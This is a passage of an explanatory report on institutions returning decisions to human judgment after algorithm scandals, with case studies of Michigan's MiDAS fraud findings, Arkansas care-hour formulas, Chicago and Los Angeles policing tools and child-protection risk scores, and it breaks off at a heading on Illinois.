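# Going Back to Human Judgment After an Algorithm Scandal

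## What going back to human judgment means and how to tell whether it helped

Many institutions use algorithms to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. An algorithm may pick which benefit claims an office checks for fraud, which streets the police patrol or which posts a social network takes down. When one of these systems fails in public, the institution often switches it off and hands the decisions back to people. Britain's exam boards did this in August 2020, when they replaced an algorithm's grades with teachers' grades. The Australian government gave up Robodebt, a scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, after thousands of people had received wrong ones.

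Switching a system off responds to a grievance, but it also changes how the institution decides every later case, and nobody can tell from the grievance alone whether those decisions will be better. The caseworkers who take over may wrongly accuse fewer people than the algorithm did, more people, or about as many but different ones.

### Kinds of system and kinds of return

An algorithm, in the broad sense needed here, is a fixed procedure that makes or recommends a decision about a case. It can be a written formula, such as adding up the points on a care assessment and looking up the weekly hours of help in a table. It can be a statistical score with weights based on past cases, which gives a new claim a high number if it resembles claims that turned out to be wrong. A trained model, such as a facial recognition system, also learns from past examples, but it has so many adjustable quantities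 that no official could work out a result by hand. A simple system can still cause a scandal, as Robodebt did with little more than arithmetic.

How much the algorithm decides matters too. Under full automation, its output takes effect unless somebody objects. When it only advises, a caseworker sees the output and chooses. Human oversight means that a person must be able to review, override or stop an automated decision. This oversight can be minimal, and an institution may announce a return to human judgment when it has only required someone to sign the decisions.

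*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes abandoning an algorithm from repairing it. Repair keeps the automation and fixes the flaw. For example, the American health software company Epic rebuilt its model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with different inputs and a different target after outside researchers found it inadequate. A withdrawal is the institution's decision to stop using the algorithm. A suspension is a withdrawal that the institution announces as temporary, and reinstatement is the return of the old system or of a successor that does the same job. Durability is how long a withdrawal, ban or safety rule stays in force and is followed in practice after the public stops paying attention.

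Human judgment does not always replace a withdrawn algorithm. Professionals may take over the decisions, as when a teacher grades students or a nurse assesses patients. But the office may instead return to its earlier procedure, give staff a checklist (which is a simple algorithm on paper), or select cases at random. Sometimes nothing replaces the algorithm, and the checks stop.

Judging any of these requires a baseline, which is the quality of the decisions made by the people or procedure used for comparison. It also requires separate counts of two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that the procedure wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraud. A false negative is a case that it should have flagged but didn't, such as a real fraud or a child in danger. The same terms apply to automated safeguards, which are algorithms meant to prevent harm. For a filter that removes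 violent posts, a false positive is a harmless post that it removes, and a false negative is a violent post that it leaves up.

### Two surveys of withdrawn systems

Nobody keeps an official list of withdrawals, so two research teams made their own. One worked for the Data Justice Lab, a research group that studies the effects of data systems on society. Its report, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), lists 61 government systems that an authority had cancelled or paused, 33 of them in North America. Between February and September 2020, the team asked researchers and campaign groups for examples from Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and searched news reports and government documents by keyword. They wrote longer case studies of 12 of the systems, drawing on 23 interviews.

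Only 31 of the 61 systems were already in use when the authority stopped them. Nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, in places where the police may never have used the technology. Policing and law account for 32 of the 61, and the detection of welfare and benefits fraud for 12. The team recorded the reasons, sometimes more than one per case. Doubts inside government about effectiveness appeared in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical press investigations in 24, legal action in 19, and official worry about privacy, fairness or bias in 13.

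Redden and colleagues admit that their list is probably incomplete, since they could find only what was already public. It would miss any system that an agency dropped quietly. Their case studies cover why each system stopped, how it worked, what is known of its impact and what might happen next, but were not designed to measure how well its replacement made decisions.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns, including some that failed. They collected cases from activists, the research literature and three databases of AI incidents, then chose the 40 for variety and for the amount of public documentation. In 24 cases the owner had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place, and in the other 16 it was still in use. Because the team chose the cases by hand, 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

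They sort the events into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or drop out:

- **Discovery:** the public learns that the system exists, or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, by testing the system's outputs or by requesting records of how officials designed it.
- **Dissemination:** they take the evidence to the press, to social media or to the street.
- **Dialogue:** the owner responds, often with a denial. When a user reported harmful advice from Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
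- **Decision:** the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces the issue.
- **Death:** the institution moves to something else and deals, or fails to deal, with past harm.

Most owners did not reopen past decisions at this last stage. A return to human judgment therefore usually helps future applicants but not the people whose cases caused the scandal. The British exam grades are one of the few exceptions.

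Seven factors separated quick withdrawals from slow or failed ones. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments apply to people who may not know about them. Stand-alone tools were easier to drop than systems on which other procedures depend; after American courts struck down algorithms that allocated care, officials scrambled to find a new process, for instance by training human assessors. Critics benefited from early public notice, outside access for audits, press coverage, and a plainly stated purpose they could argue against. The legal setting also mattered, because a new ban took far less time than a lawsuit under existing law.

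All seven concern visibility, leverage or the cost of switching. None concerns how the algorithm's error rate compared with that of the people who did the job before. That may be partly because Johnson and colleagues worked from public sources, and they suspect that owners had other, undisclosed reasons, such as money. Still, the omission is a reason not to treat a withdrawal as proof that the algorithm was worse than people.

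### Formulas against experts

Psychologists had been comparing formulas with experts for decades before these scandals. They call it clinical prediction when a professional weighs the information in his or her head, and statistical or mechanical prediction when a rule combines it the same way every time. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better overall. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies.

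So in more than half of the studies the formula had no substantial lead. The case for formulas is still good, because they beat clinicians much more often than they lose to them, and a formula that only ties with an expert is usually cheaper. But that case applies to formulas that somebody built from real outcomes and then tested against them. The average 10% lead does not carry over to a debt formula with a false assumption inside it. An office also needs its own baseline, because it cannot use the average to estimate how its caseworkers compare with its system.

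### Why people drop an algorithm that errs

People often prefer an expert to a formula even when the formula does at least as well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments testing the hypothesis that this is because people forgive mistakes in a person that they will not forgive in a machine.

In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They read the files of real past applicants and guessed each student's eventual percentile in the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same files. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group watched the model do the same, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to bet on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with real money at stake.

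The model was the better choice in every group. On the paid forecasts, it missed by 22 percentiles on average, while participants missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had only seen the model forecast. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

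Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, found the same effect in a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. The effect appeared again when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation. In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the reluctance persisted under three different payment rules. The effect is not overwhelming, though. In the largest experiment, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Among participants who had seen the model win, one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant.

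Work from 2025 and 2026 has complicated the picture. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments, one of them a direct replication of an influential earlier study. Blatant mistakes, the kind that someone with little expertise can confidently recognise, put people off more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. Scandals involve blatant mistakes, so on this account the public's reaction to a false debt notice may have less to do with machines than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests.

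People sometimes blame the human. In the experiment behind *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged an expert who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell and trust in the AI did not change significantly, although the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two was significant.

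Two large reviews measured general attitudes to AI using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which approached zero in the most recent years. Public safety was among the areas with more negative responses. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers 163 studies and 82,078 people, found that people prefer AI (d = 0.27) when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for individual treatment, and otherwise prefer humans (d = −0.50). Decisions about a disabled claimant's care hours or a pupil's final grade would surely be among the cases where people prefer humans.

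Letting people adjust an algorithm's output slightly may be an alternative to withdrawing a system they would otherwise reject. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model. Of those who could only accept or reject the model's forecast, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust it by up to 50 bicycles. The people who could adjust it also made more accurate forecasts on average. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. But the participants were working for a laboratory bonus, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what an institution would decide under political and press pressure.

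### Errors that nobody sees

Dietvorst and colleagues could say which forecaster was better because they knew how every student had turned out. People deciding whose judgment to trust need to know the outcomes too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the inaccurate adviser was no less persuasive than the accurate one, persuading them 48% of the time compared with 38%.

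A benefits office usually doesn't know whether its decisions were right. It learns the truth about the claims it investigates but almost nothing about the claims it pays without a check, which are the great majority. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which the procedure being tested also determines which outcomes anyone sees. The problem is worse in child protection, because if social workers take a child into care, nobody can find out what would have happened at home.

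Scandals draw more attention to false accusations than to missed cases. An honest person who gets a false debt notice knows it is false and can call a journalist or join a class action, but undetected fraud has no victim who knows about it. In the Australian scheme and a similar one in Michigan, both among the case studies by Redden and colleagues, the outcry came from people wrongly accused. Missed cases can also cause an outcry, but the harm has to be as terrible as violence before they make the news. One example, included by Johnson and colleagues, is VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for rating the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Its critics object that it rated dangerous men too low.

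### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a year, 50 of them are wrong, and the staff can check 100. One year an algorithm picks the 100, and 30 of those are wrong. After a scandal the office withdraws the algorithm. The next year, with the same mix of claims, caseworkers pick 100 by judgment, and 15 are wrong. These figures are invented, and they favour the algorithm only because research comparing formulas with experts makes that a reasonable starting point.

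The algorithm's 100 checks include 100 − 30 = 70 false positives, and it leaves 50 − 30 = 20 false negatives. The caseworkers produce 85 false positives and 35 false negatives. The table adds a random draw of 100 claims and a more cautious office, where caseworkers check only 40 claims but catch wrong ones at the same rate (15 in every 100 checks).

| Invented figures | Algorithm, 100 checks | Caseworkers, 100 checks | Random draw, 100 checks | Caseworkers, 40 checks |
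|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 30 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| False positives | 70 | 85 | 95 | 34 |
| False negatives | 20 | 35 | 45 | 44 |
| Share of the 950 correct claims flagged | 7.4% | 8.9% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Share of the 50 wrong claims missed | 40% | 70% | 90% | 88% |

When the caseworkers and the algorithm each make 100 checks, the caseworkers produce more false positives and miss more wrong claims. The cautious office is perhaps the most likely outcome after a scandal. Its caseworkers choose claims no better than before but check fewer of them, so false positives fall from 70 to 34 while missed wrong claims rise from 20 to 44. Complaints halve along with the false positives, so anyone who judges by complaints will conclude that the return to human judgment worked.

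The totals also leave out facts that could justify the withdrawal. If every flag triggers an automatic debt notice, the algorithm's 70 false positives become 70 false debts. If a caseworker reads the file first, they may lead only to 70 polite letters, so repairing the step after the flag would be enough. The errors may also fall unevenly. Suppose that 200 of the 950 correct claims come from immigrants, and that 49 of the algorithm's 70 false positives are among them. Then the algorithm flags 24.5% of immigrants with correct claims and 2.8% of everyone else with correct claims. Caseworkers whose 85 false positives were spread evenly would flag about 9% of both groups. They would be less accurate but much fairer, and counting errors can't settle whether accuracy or fairness should matter more.

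The office would find it hard to discover any of this for itself, because it does not know that 50 claims are wrong. It could check a random sample of the 900 claims that nobody flagged, of which 2.2% are wrong in the algorithm's year and 3.9% in the caseworkers' year. But a sample of 100 would contain about two wrong claims in one year and four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To tell the two years apart reliably, the office would have to check roughly 600 of the 900 claims each year, nearly all of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

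A cheaper way to compare the algorithm with caseworkers is to have each pick 100 claims from the same pile, then check both lists. If one list contains 15 more wrong claims than the other, it also misses 15 fewer, however many wrong claims are in the pile. The difficulty is that the algorithm has to keep producing its list, and somebody has to act on it, just after the public has learned whom it falsely accused.

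## Benefits and policing systems dropped in the United States, 2013 to 2020

Among four well-known American withdrawals, only the one in Los Angeles had a test that compared the software with people on the same cases, and two of the researchers who ran it had founded the company that sold the software. The evidence for Michigan, Arkansas and Chicago comes from case reviews, court records and audits, which cover the withdrawn systems' errors much better than the decisions made afterward.

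### Michigan: fraud findings by computer

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. In October 2013 it moved its claims to a new computer system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which also searched for fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a lawsuit by people whom the agency had accused, describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed rules that the agency had supplied, in these steps:

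1. MiDAS compared what employers had reported with what the claimant had reported.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the rules treated them as having deceived the agency on purpose.
4. If they did reply, certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even when the claimant denied any intention to deceive.
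5. MiDAS sent out notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the state could seize tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, and the program had no way to establish it. The first step was also unreliable, because employers often reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the wages evenly across the quarter. For example, if a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would give her $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have worked throughout her claim.

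The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended this averaging for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. They also urged managers to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. They proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision for an examiner to review, and that a manager approve any disagreement. The agency fully automated the decisions instead. Its new questionnaire also did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

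Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, drew benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer later objected that she had quit voluntarily, and an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had stopped checking because she was no longer claiming benefits. More than a year later, the agency billed her for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

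In August 2015 the agency switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud decisions, the function that had done the damage, but kept the rest of the system. *Automated Stategraft*, by Rachael Kohl, a law professor who had represented accused claimants, cites the vendor's recollection that officials asked for the change only after newspapers had taken up the story. In a later court settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings. A new law prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

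### How many of the accusations were wrong

The best-known reversal rate, 93%, comes from an early review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. Kohl and others have since applied it to all the accusations, but the complete review found a lower rate. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff re-examined 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and passed to an investigator. Together that makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases.

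The gap between 85% and 44% may not reflect the benefit of having a person involved. The cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with, and agency staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the program. Even if those cases were stronger, more than two in five findings were reversed. One reason is that investigators who accepted averaged wages repeated the program's mistake. In a partial count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounted for 72% of 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement.

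In most of the reversed cases, the agency found that people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In the averaging cases, reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers would not do. Some people who had worked while claiming therefore probably had their findings reversed only because records were missing. The 44,000 were wrongly flagged for fraud, and a smaller, unknown number were wrongly flagged for overpayment.

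The state also had a financial interest in the outcome, because penalties went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. But it treated a finding as final if the person had missed the 30-day deadline, even if the notice had gone to an old address, and Kohl reports that some people were still losing wages years later. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit cleared two agency supervisors who had been sued, finding that the remaining plaintiffs had shown no violation of clearly established law.

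### What staff did after August 2015

From then on, trained staff made every fraud finding, and they contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. No published study seems to have measured how accurate these findings were. In the 12 months to September 2016, which covers nearly the whole first year of human decisions, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them. This is only a rough guide to accuracy, because it includes every kind of dispute and people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

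The number of accusations is easier to follow. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency made nearly 68,000 fraud findings, counting those that went to appeal, or about 3,000 a month. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) gives later figures for the two kinds of case in which staff most often find deliberate misstatement:

| Year | Cases opened for investigation | Fraud penalties |
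|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,506 | $36,756 |
| 2019 | 7,782 | $372,250 |
| 2022 | 14,899 | $3,941,645 |
| 2023, part of the year | 30,938 | $12,474,874 |

Penalties for all of 2018 totaled only about $8,000 more than the penalty in Cahoo's bill. The comparison is rough, since the later figures cover opened cases of certain types and the earlier ones cover findings. MiDAS had also reviewed claims from as early as 2007, and the legislature had cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. Still, a fall this steep fits the cautious office in the worked example. The figures rose again after the pandemic, which the agency attributes largely to more checks against government databases and better replies from employers. By then, computers had gone back to supplying leads for people to decide on.

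### Whether the scandal led to the pandemic fraud

In spring 2020 Michigan's unemployment rate rose from 3.6% to 24% in two months. Between mid-March and late October the state's unemployment agency received about 3.8 million claims, more than in the previous six years combined. A study by the accounting firm Deloitte estimated that the state paid $8.4 billion to $8.51 billion on potentially fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021, and avoided paying another $43.7 billion (Michigan Public, 2021). In January 2023 the state auditor general put payments to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, a broader category than fraud, at $10.2 billion, according to Bridge Michigan.

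The Michigan agency was still looking for fraud when the pandemic began, more than four years after automatic fraud findings ended. Fraud Manager, a separate automated tool, was working normally and screened new claims against six main criteria, such as suspicious bank routing numbers. The agency also had 76 people in its investigations unit. Deloitte's first report, which the Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020) published, lists seven causes of fraud, all of which started in or after March 2020.

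| Control | What changed | Period in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations unit | Staff moved to other work, many to the telephones | 30 March to 22 May, when a small team returned |
| Ten-day hold, which let employers dispute a claim | Dropped | 31 March to 24 September |
| Timing of Fraud Manager | Programming error let first payments go out before the evening screening | 31 March to 19 May |
| Fraud Manager's criteria | Five of six switched off | From 13 April; restored between 22 May and 29 June |
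| Proof of identity | Staff accepted answers by telephone | 11 April to 28 July |

Staff told Deloitte that most of these changes were meant to speed up payment. Legislators were pressing for faster payment, and 20 of them demanded new leadership at the agency in June because people were still waiting. On 27 May the agency estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion in higher-risk claims before Fraud Manager screened them.

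False positives at the time did play a part. The agency turned off a check of driving licences because it flagged honest people who had married and changed their name, or who held a licence from another state. A programming error in that change then released payments that other checks had stopped. Neither Deloitte nor press accounts of the auditor general's report give the earlier MiDAS accusations as a reason for any of this. The press accounts cite the removal of controls to speed up claims. The agency's director in 2020 had co-written a newspaper article two years earlier about undoing the harm of MiDAS's fraud findings, so a connection is conceivable, but none of these investigations draws one. Other states without such a scandal also reassigned staff and suffered heavy fraud. The Labor Department's inspector general put likely fraudulent payments nationally at more than $76 billion.

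People were a weak point as well as software, because they could overrule correct fraud alarms. The agency took on more than 1,800 contractors to answer calls and settle simple cases. Prosecutors charged one of them with releasing over $2 million in fraudulent claims, and a lead claims examiner with using his login to override the computer's fraud stops.

Fraud fell after the controls returned, though the easing of the emergency may also have contributed. More than 99% of the estimated impostor fraud took place in the first 90 days, and the State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti-fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021) gives a rate of 0.57% for impostor fraud and deliberate misstatement from October 2020 to September 2021. In December 2021 the governor ordered the agency to use Fraud Manager or similar technology consistently and never to suspend it without approval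 from the head of the labour department. The order is compatible with Michigan's law against letting a computer decide fraud alone, because a person can review a payment after the software stops it.

On 9 November 2026 Michigan replaced MiDAS with a platform called MiUI. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want it to automate routine work so that staff have more time for complicated claims. Deloitte, which investigated the pandemic failures, won the $78 million contract to build the replacement. It is too early for figures on its errors.

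### Arkansas: hours of care by formula

Arkansas pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled and elderly people at home, so that they do not have to move to a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional discretion to set the weekly hours of help. The state then adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). A nurse still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. State officials defended the change as a way to treat similar people alike, since nurses could be inconsistent.

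Some people gained hours of care, but many lost them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not changed, as Colin Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018). Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and during the case it emerged that the contractor's software did not count diabetes properly and miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. Neither clients nor nurses could have spotted it, because nobody who dealt with clients could explain how the software turned assessment answers into hours.

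Courts ended Arkansas's use of RUGs on procedural grounds. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the state to explain its cuts better. A state judge then blocked the algorithm for the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. In May 2018, the same state judge barred RUGs because officials had adopted it without proper public notice. No court decided whether RUGs set hours better or worse than nurses did.

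Nurses regained only part of their discretion. From January 2019 the contractor Optum carried out a new assessment for the state, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, which placed people in tiers that determined whether they qualified for help at all. State nurses then worked out the hours from a published table, which gave a range of minutes for each task, such as bathing or preparing a meal, according to how much help the person needed. Nurses could choose within the range, but they still had to follow a formula and could not judge the whole person as they once had. Clients could see which task had lost time, which made the decisions easier to dispute than those made under RUGs. Some long-standing clients lost their eligibility under the new rules, and Legal Aid sued again.

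Arkansas moved the same population from nurses' judgment to an algorithm to a task table within about three years. Comparing falls, hospital stays and moves to nursing homes across the three periods would have shown whether the cuts did harm, but no published evaluation appears to have done this.

### Chicago: a list of people at risk

The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which newspapers called the heat list, ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. The first version, in 2013, was based on research showing that gun violence clusters in social networks. It used records of who had been arrested together to pick out 426 people with many links to homicide victims. Engineers at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed later versions, which scored people from 0 to 500 based on factors including their age at latest arrest, their arrests for violence,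 drugs and weapons, and past shootings or assaults against them. By 2017 nearly 400,000 people had a score. The list mixed potential victims with potential attackers, so officers had to decide whether a high score called for protection or suspicion.

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first version in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that detectives had used the list to find suspects after shootings.

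Of the 405 people killed in the city in the year after the list appeared, three were on it, so the list missed more than 99% of victims. But three deaths among the 426 people listed is a rate of 0.7%, compared with about 0.015% for the city's 2.7 million residents. People on the list were therefore about 47 times as likely as the average resident to be killed. The prediction was informative, but the police did nothing with it that protected anybody, and replacing the score with an officer's judgment would not have solved that problem. The department replied that its newer versions were more accurate, which may be true, but accuracy was not the main problem the study had found.

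The department stopped using the list and a successor model on 1 November 2019, when the federal funding ended. The public learned of this in January 2020 from the city's inspector general, who criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over who could see the data. The scores also counted arrests that had never led to a conviction, so a person could move up the list because of an accusation that prosecutors had dropped.

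Chicago did not immediately replace the list with another list of people. Police kept using several other algorithms in their district command rooms, where officers and analysts combined camera feeds, crime maps, gunshot detection and software that forecast where crime was likely. There appears to be no study of how the shutdown affected shootings, street stops or racial disparity. Comparing the years before and after would not isolate its effect, because homicides rose in 2020 by about half in Chicago and sharply across the country.

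### Los Angeles: points for people and boxes on a map

The Los Angeles Police Department ran two systems at once. LASER, which began in 2011, combined patrols in areas with a history of gun violence with bulletins about "chronic offenders". It scored people with points simple enough to add up by hand: five for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for a previous arrest with a handgun, five for violent crime on the record, and one for each recent "quality" contact with the police. The last item could keep raising a person's score, because officers looked out for people on the bulletins and stopped them, which added another point.

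In March 2019 the department's inspector general published a review of both systems. It found that police divisions had chosen chronic offenders inconsistently. Of those chosen, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no arrest for a gun crime, although the programme was meant to reduce gun violence. An earlier study by consultants who had helped to design LASER had credited it with a fall in gun crime in the first division to use it, but the inspector general did not find convincing evidence that it worked. The department had suspended the bulletins in 2018, and the chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of LASER in April 2019.

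PredPol forecast where crimes would happen and held no information about individuals. Each day it used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark the 500-by-500-foot squares where new ones were most likely. In its model, which came from the study of earthquakes, some places have a steady background rate of crime, and each new burglary raises the risk nearby for a while, much as a tremor makes aftershocks more likely. The inspector general could not say whether PredPol reduced crime, because the department's records of how long officers had spent in the squares were unreliable.

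*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by George Mohler, Martin Short, Sean Malinowski and colleagues, had reported more favourable results from Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham had founded PredPol, and Malinowski was a Los Angeles police officer. The software and the police's own crime analysts each marked the same number of map squares for the same shifts, and the software's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much of the crime that followed. In Los Angeles the researchers also chose at random each day whether patrols got the software's map or the analysts'. An average amount of patrol time was associated with 7.4% less crime on days with the software's map, but there was no statistically significant effect on days with the analysts'.

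Random assignment is a strength of the trial. The first result is more convincing because counting crimes in squares leaves little room for interpretation. The second is weaker because a significant effect on one set of days and a non-significant one on another do not by themselves establish a difference between the two. The financial stake is a reason for outsiders to repeat the trial. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND ran a similar trial with different software in Shreveport, Louisiana. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), they found no significant effect on property crime compared with conventional hot-spot patrols, but noted that the trial was small and that police districts had applied it unevenly.

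Neither result addresses the main objection, which was about race. Software trained on police records may send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already watch most closely. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests in the Los Angeles trial between days when officers used the software's map and days when they used the analysts' map. Both maps could still have been equally unfair, since the analysts worked from the same crime reports.

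Moore ended PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost during the pandemic. The department moved to what it called data-informed, community-focused policing, in which officers and analysts use crime data and local consultation to choose which areas to focus on. Activists from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued that this kept much of the old approach under another name. If the field trial's results are right, the analysts who took over would have predicted less of the crime than the software did. Nobody seems to have tested that, or published a study isolating the effect of either withdrawal on crime, stops or racial disparity. Isolating those effects would be hard now because the pandemic, the 2020 protests and a 2022 restriction on stopping drivers for minor violations also changed what patrols did.

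## Child protection scores dropped in some places and kept in others, 2017 to 2026

Illinois in 2017 and Oregon in 2022 stopped using risk scores for children reported as abused or neglected. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score since 2016 despite years of criticism. The evidence is better for child protection scores than for the fraud and policing systems, because researchers have studied Allegheny's staff with and without the score, and a randomised trial in Colorado tested a closely related tool. Illinois and Oregon seem to have published no comparable test of the tools they dropped or of what they did next.

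### What a hotline worker decides

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year. A teacher, police officer, doctor or relative reports a concern about a child, and a worker must decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or not ("screening out"). State law determines some of these decisions. In Pennsylvania, the county must investigate any allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse, so staff decide only on the other reports, which are mostly about neglect. These made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

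A false positive sends a stranger into a family's home to question them for no good reason, which can be traumatic, while a false negative leaves a child in danger. Missed cases appear to be common. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together?* that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already appeared in a report that nobody investigated.

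Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners relied on professional judgment. They could look up past reports, foster care stays and arrests for everyone in the household, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh these records and could not tell whether they had read them. They often decided mainly on the allegation itself, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). They almost never found out what had happened to the children they screened out, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

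The Allegheny Family Screening Tool adds a step after the screener has reviewed the allegation and the family's history:

1. The computer gathers records on everyone named in the report, including their past contact with child protection, the courts and the jail. It does not use race.
2. For each child, it estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, the outcome that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) treats as a sign of serious danger.
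3. It turns the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.
4. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen displays a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.
5. If the score is low and there are no young children, the screen recommends against investigating. The screener can ignore this without anyone's approval.

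For all other reports, the screener sees the number and decides. The investigator who visits the home does not see the score.

### Illinois: a 90% chance of death or injury

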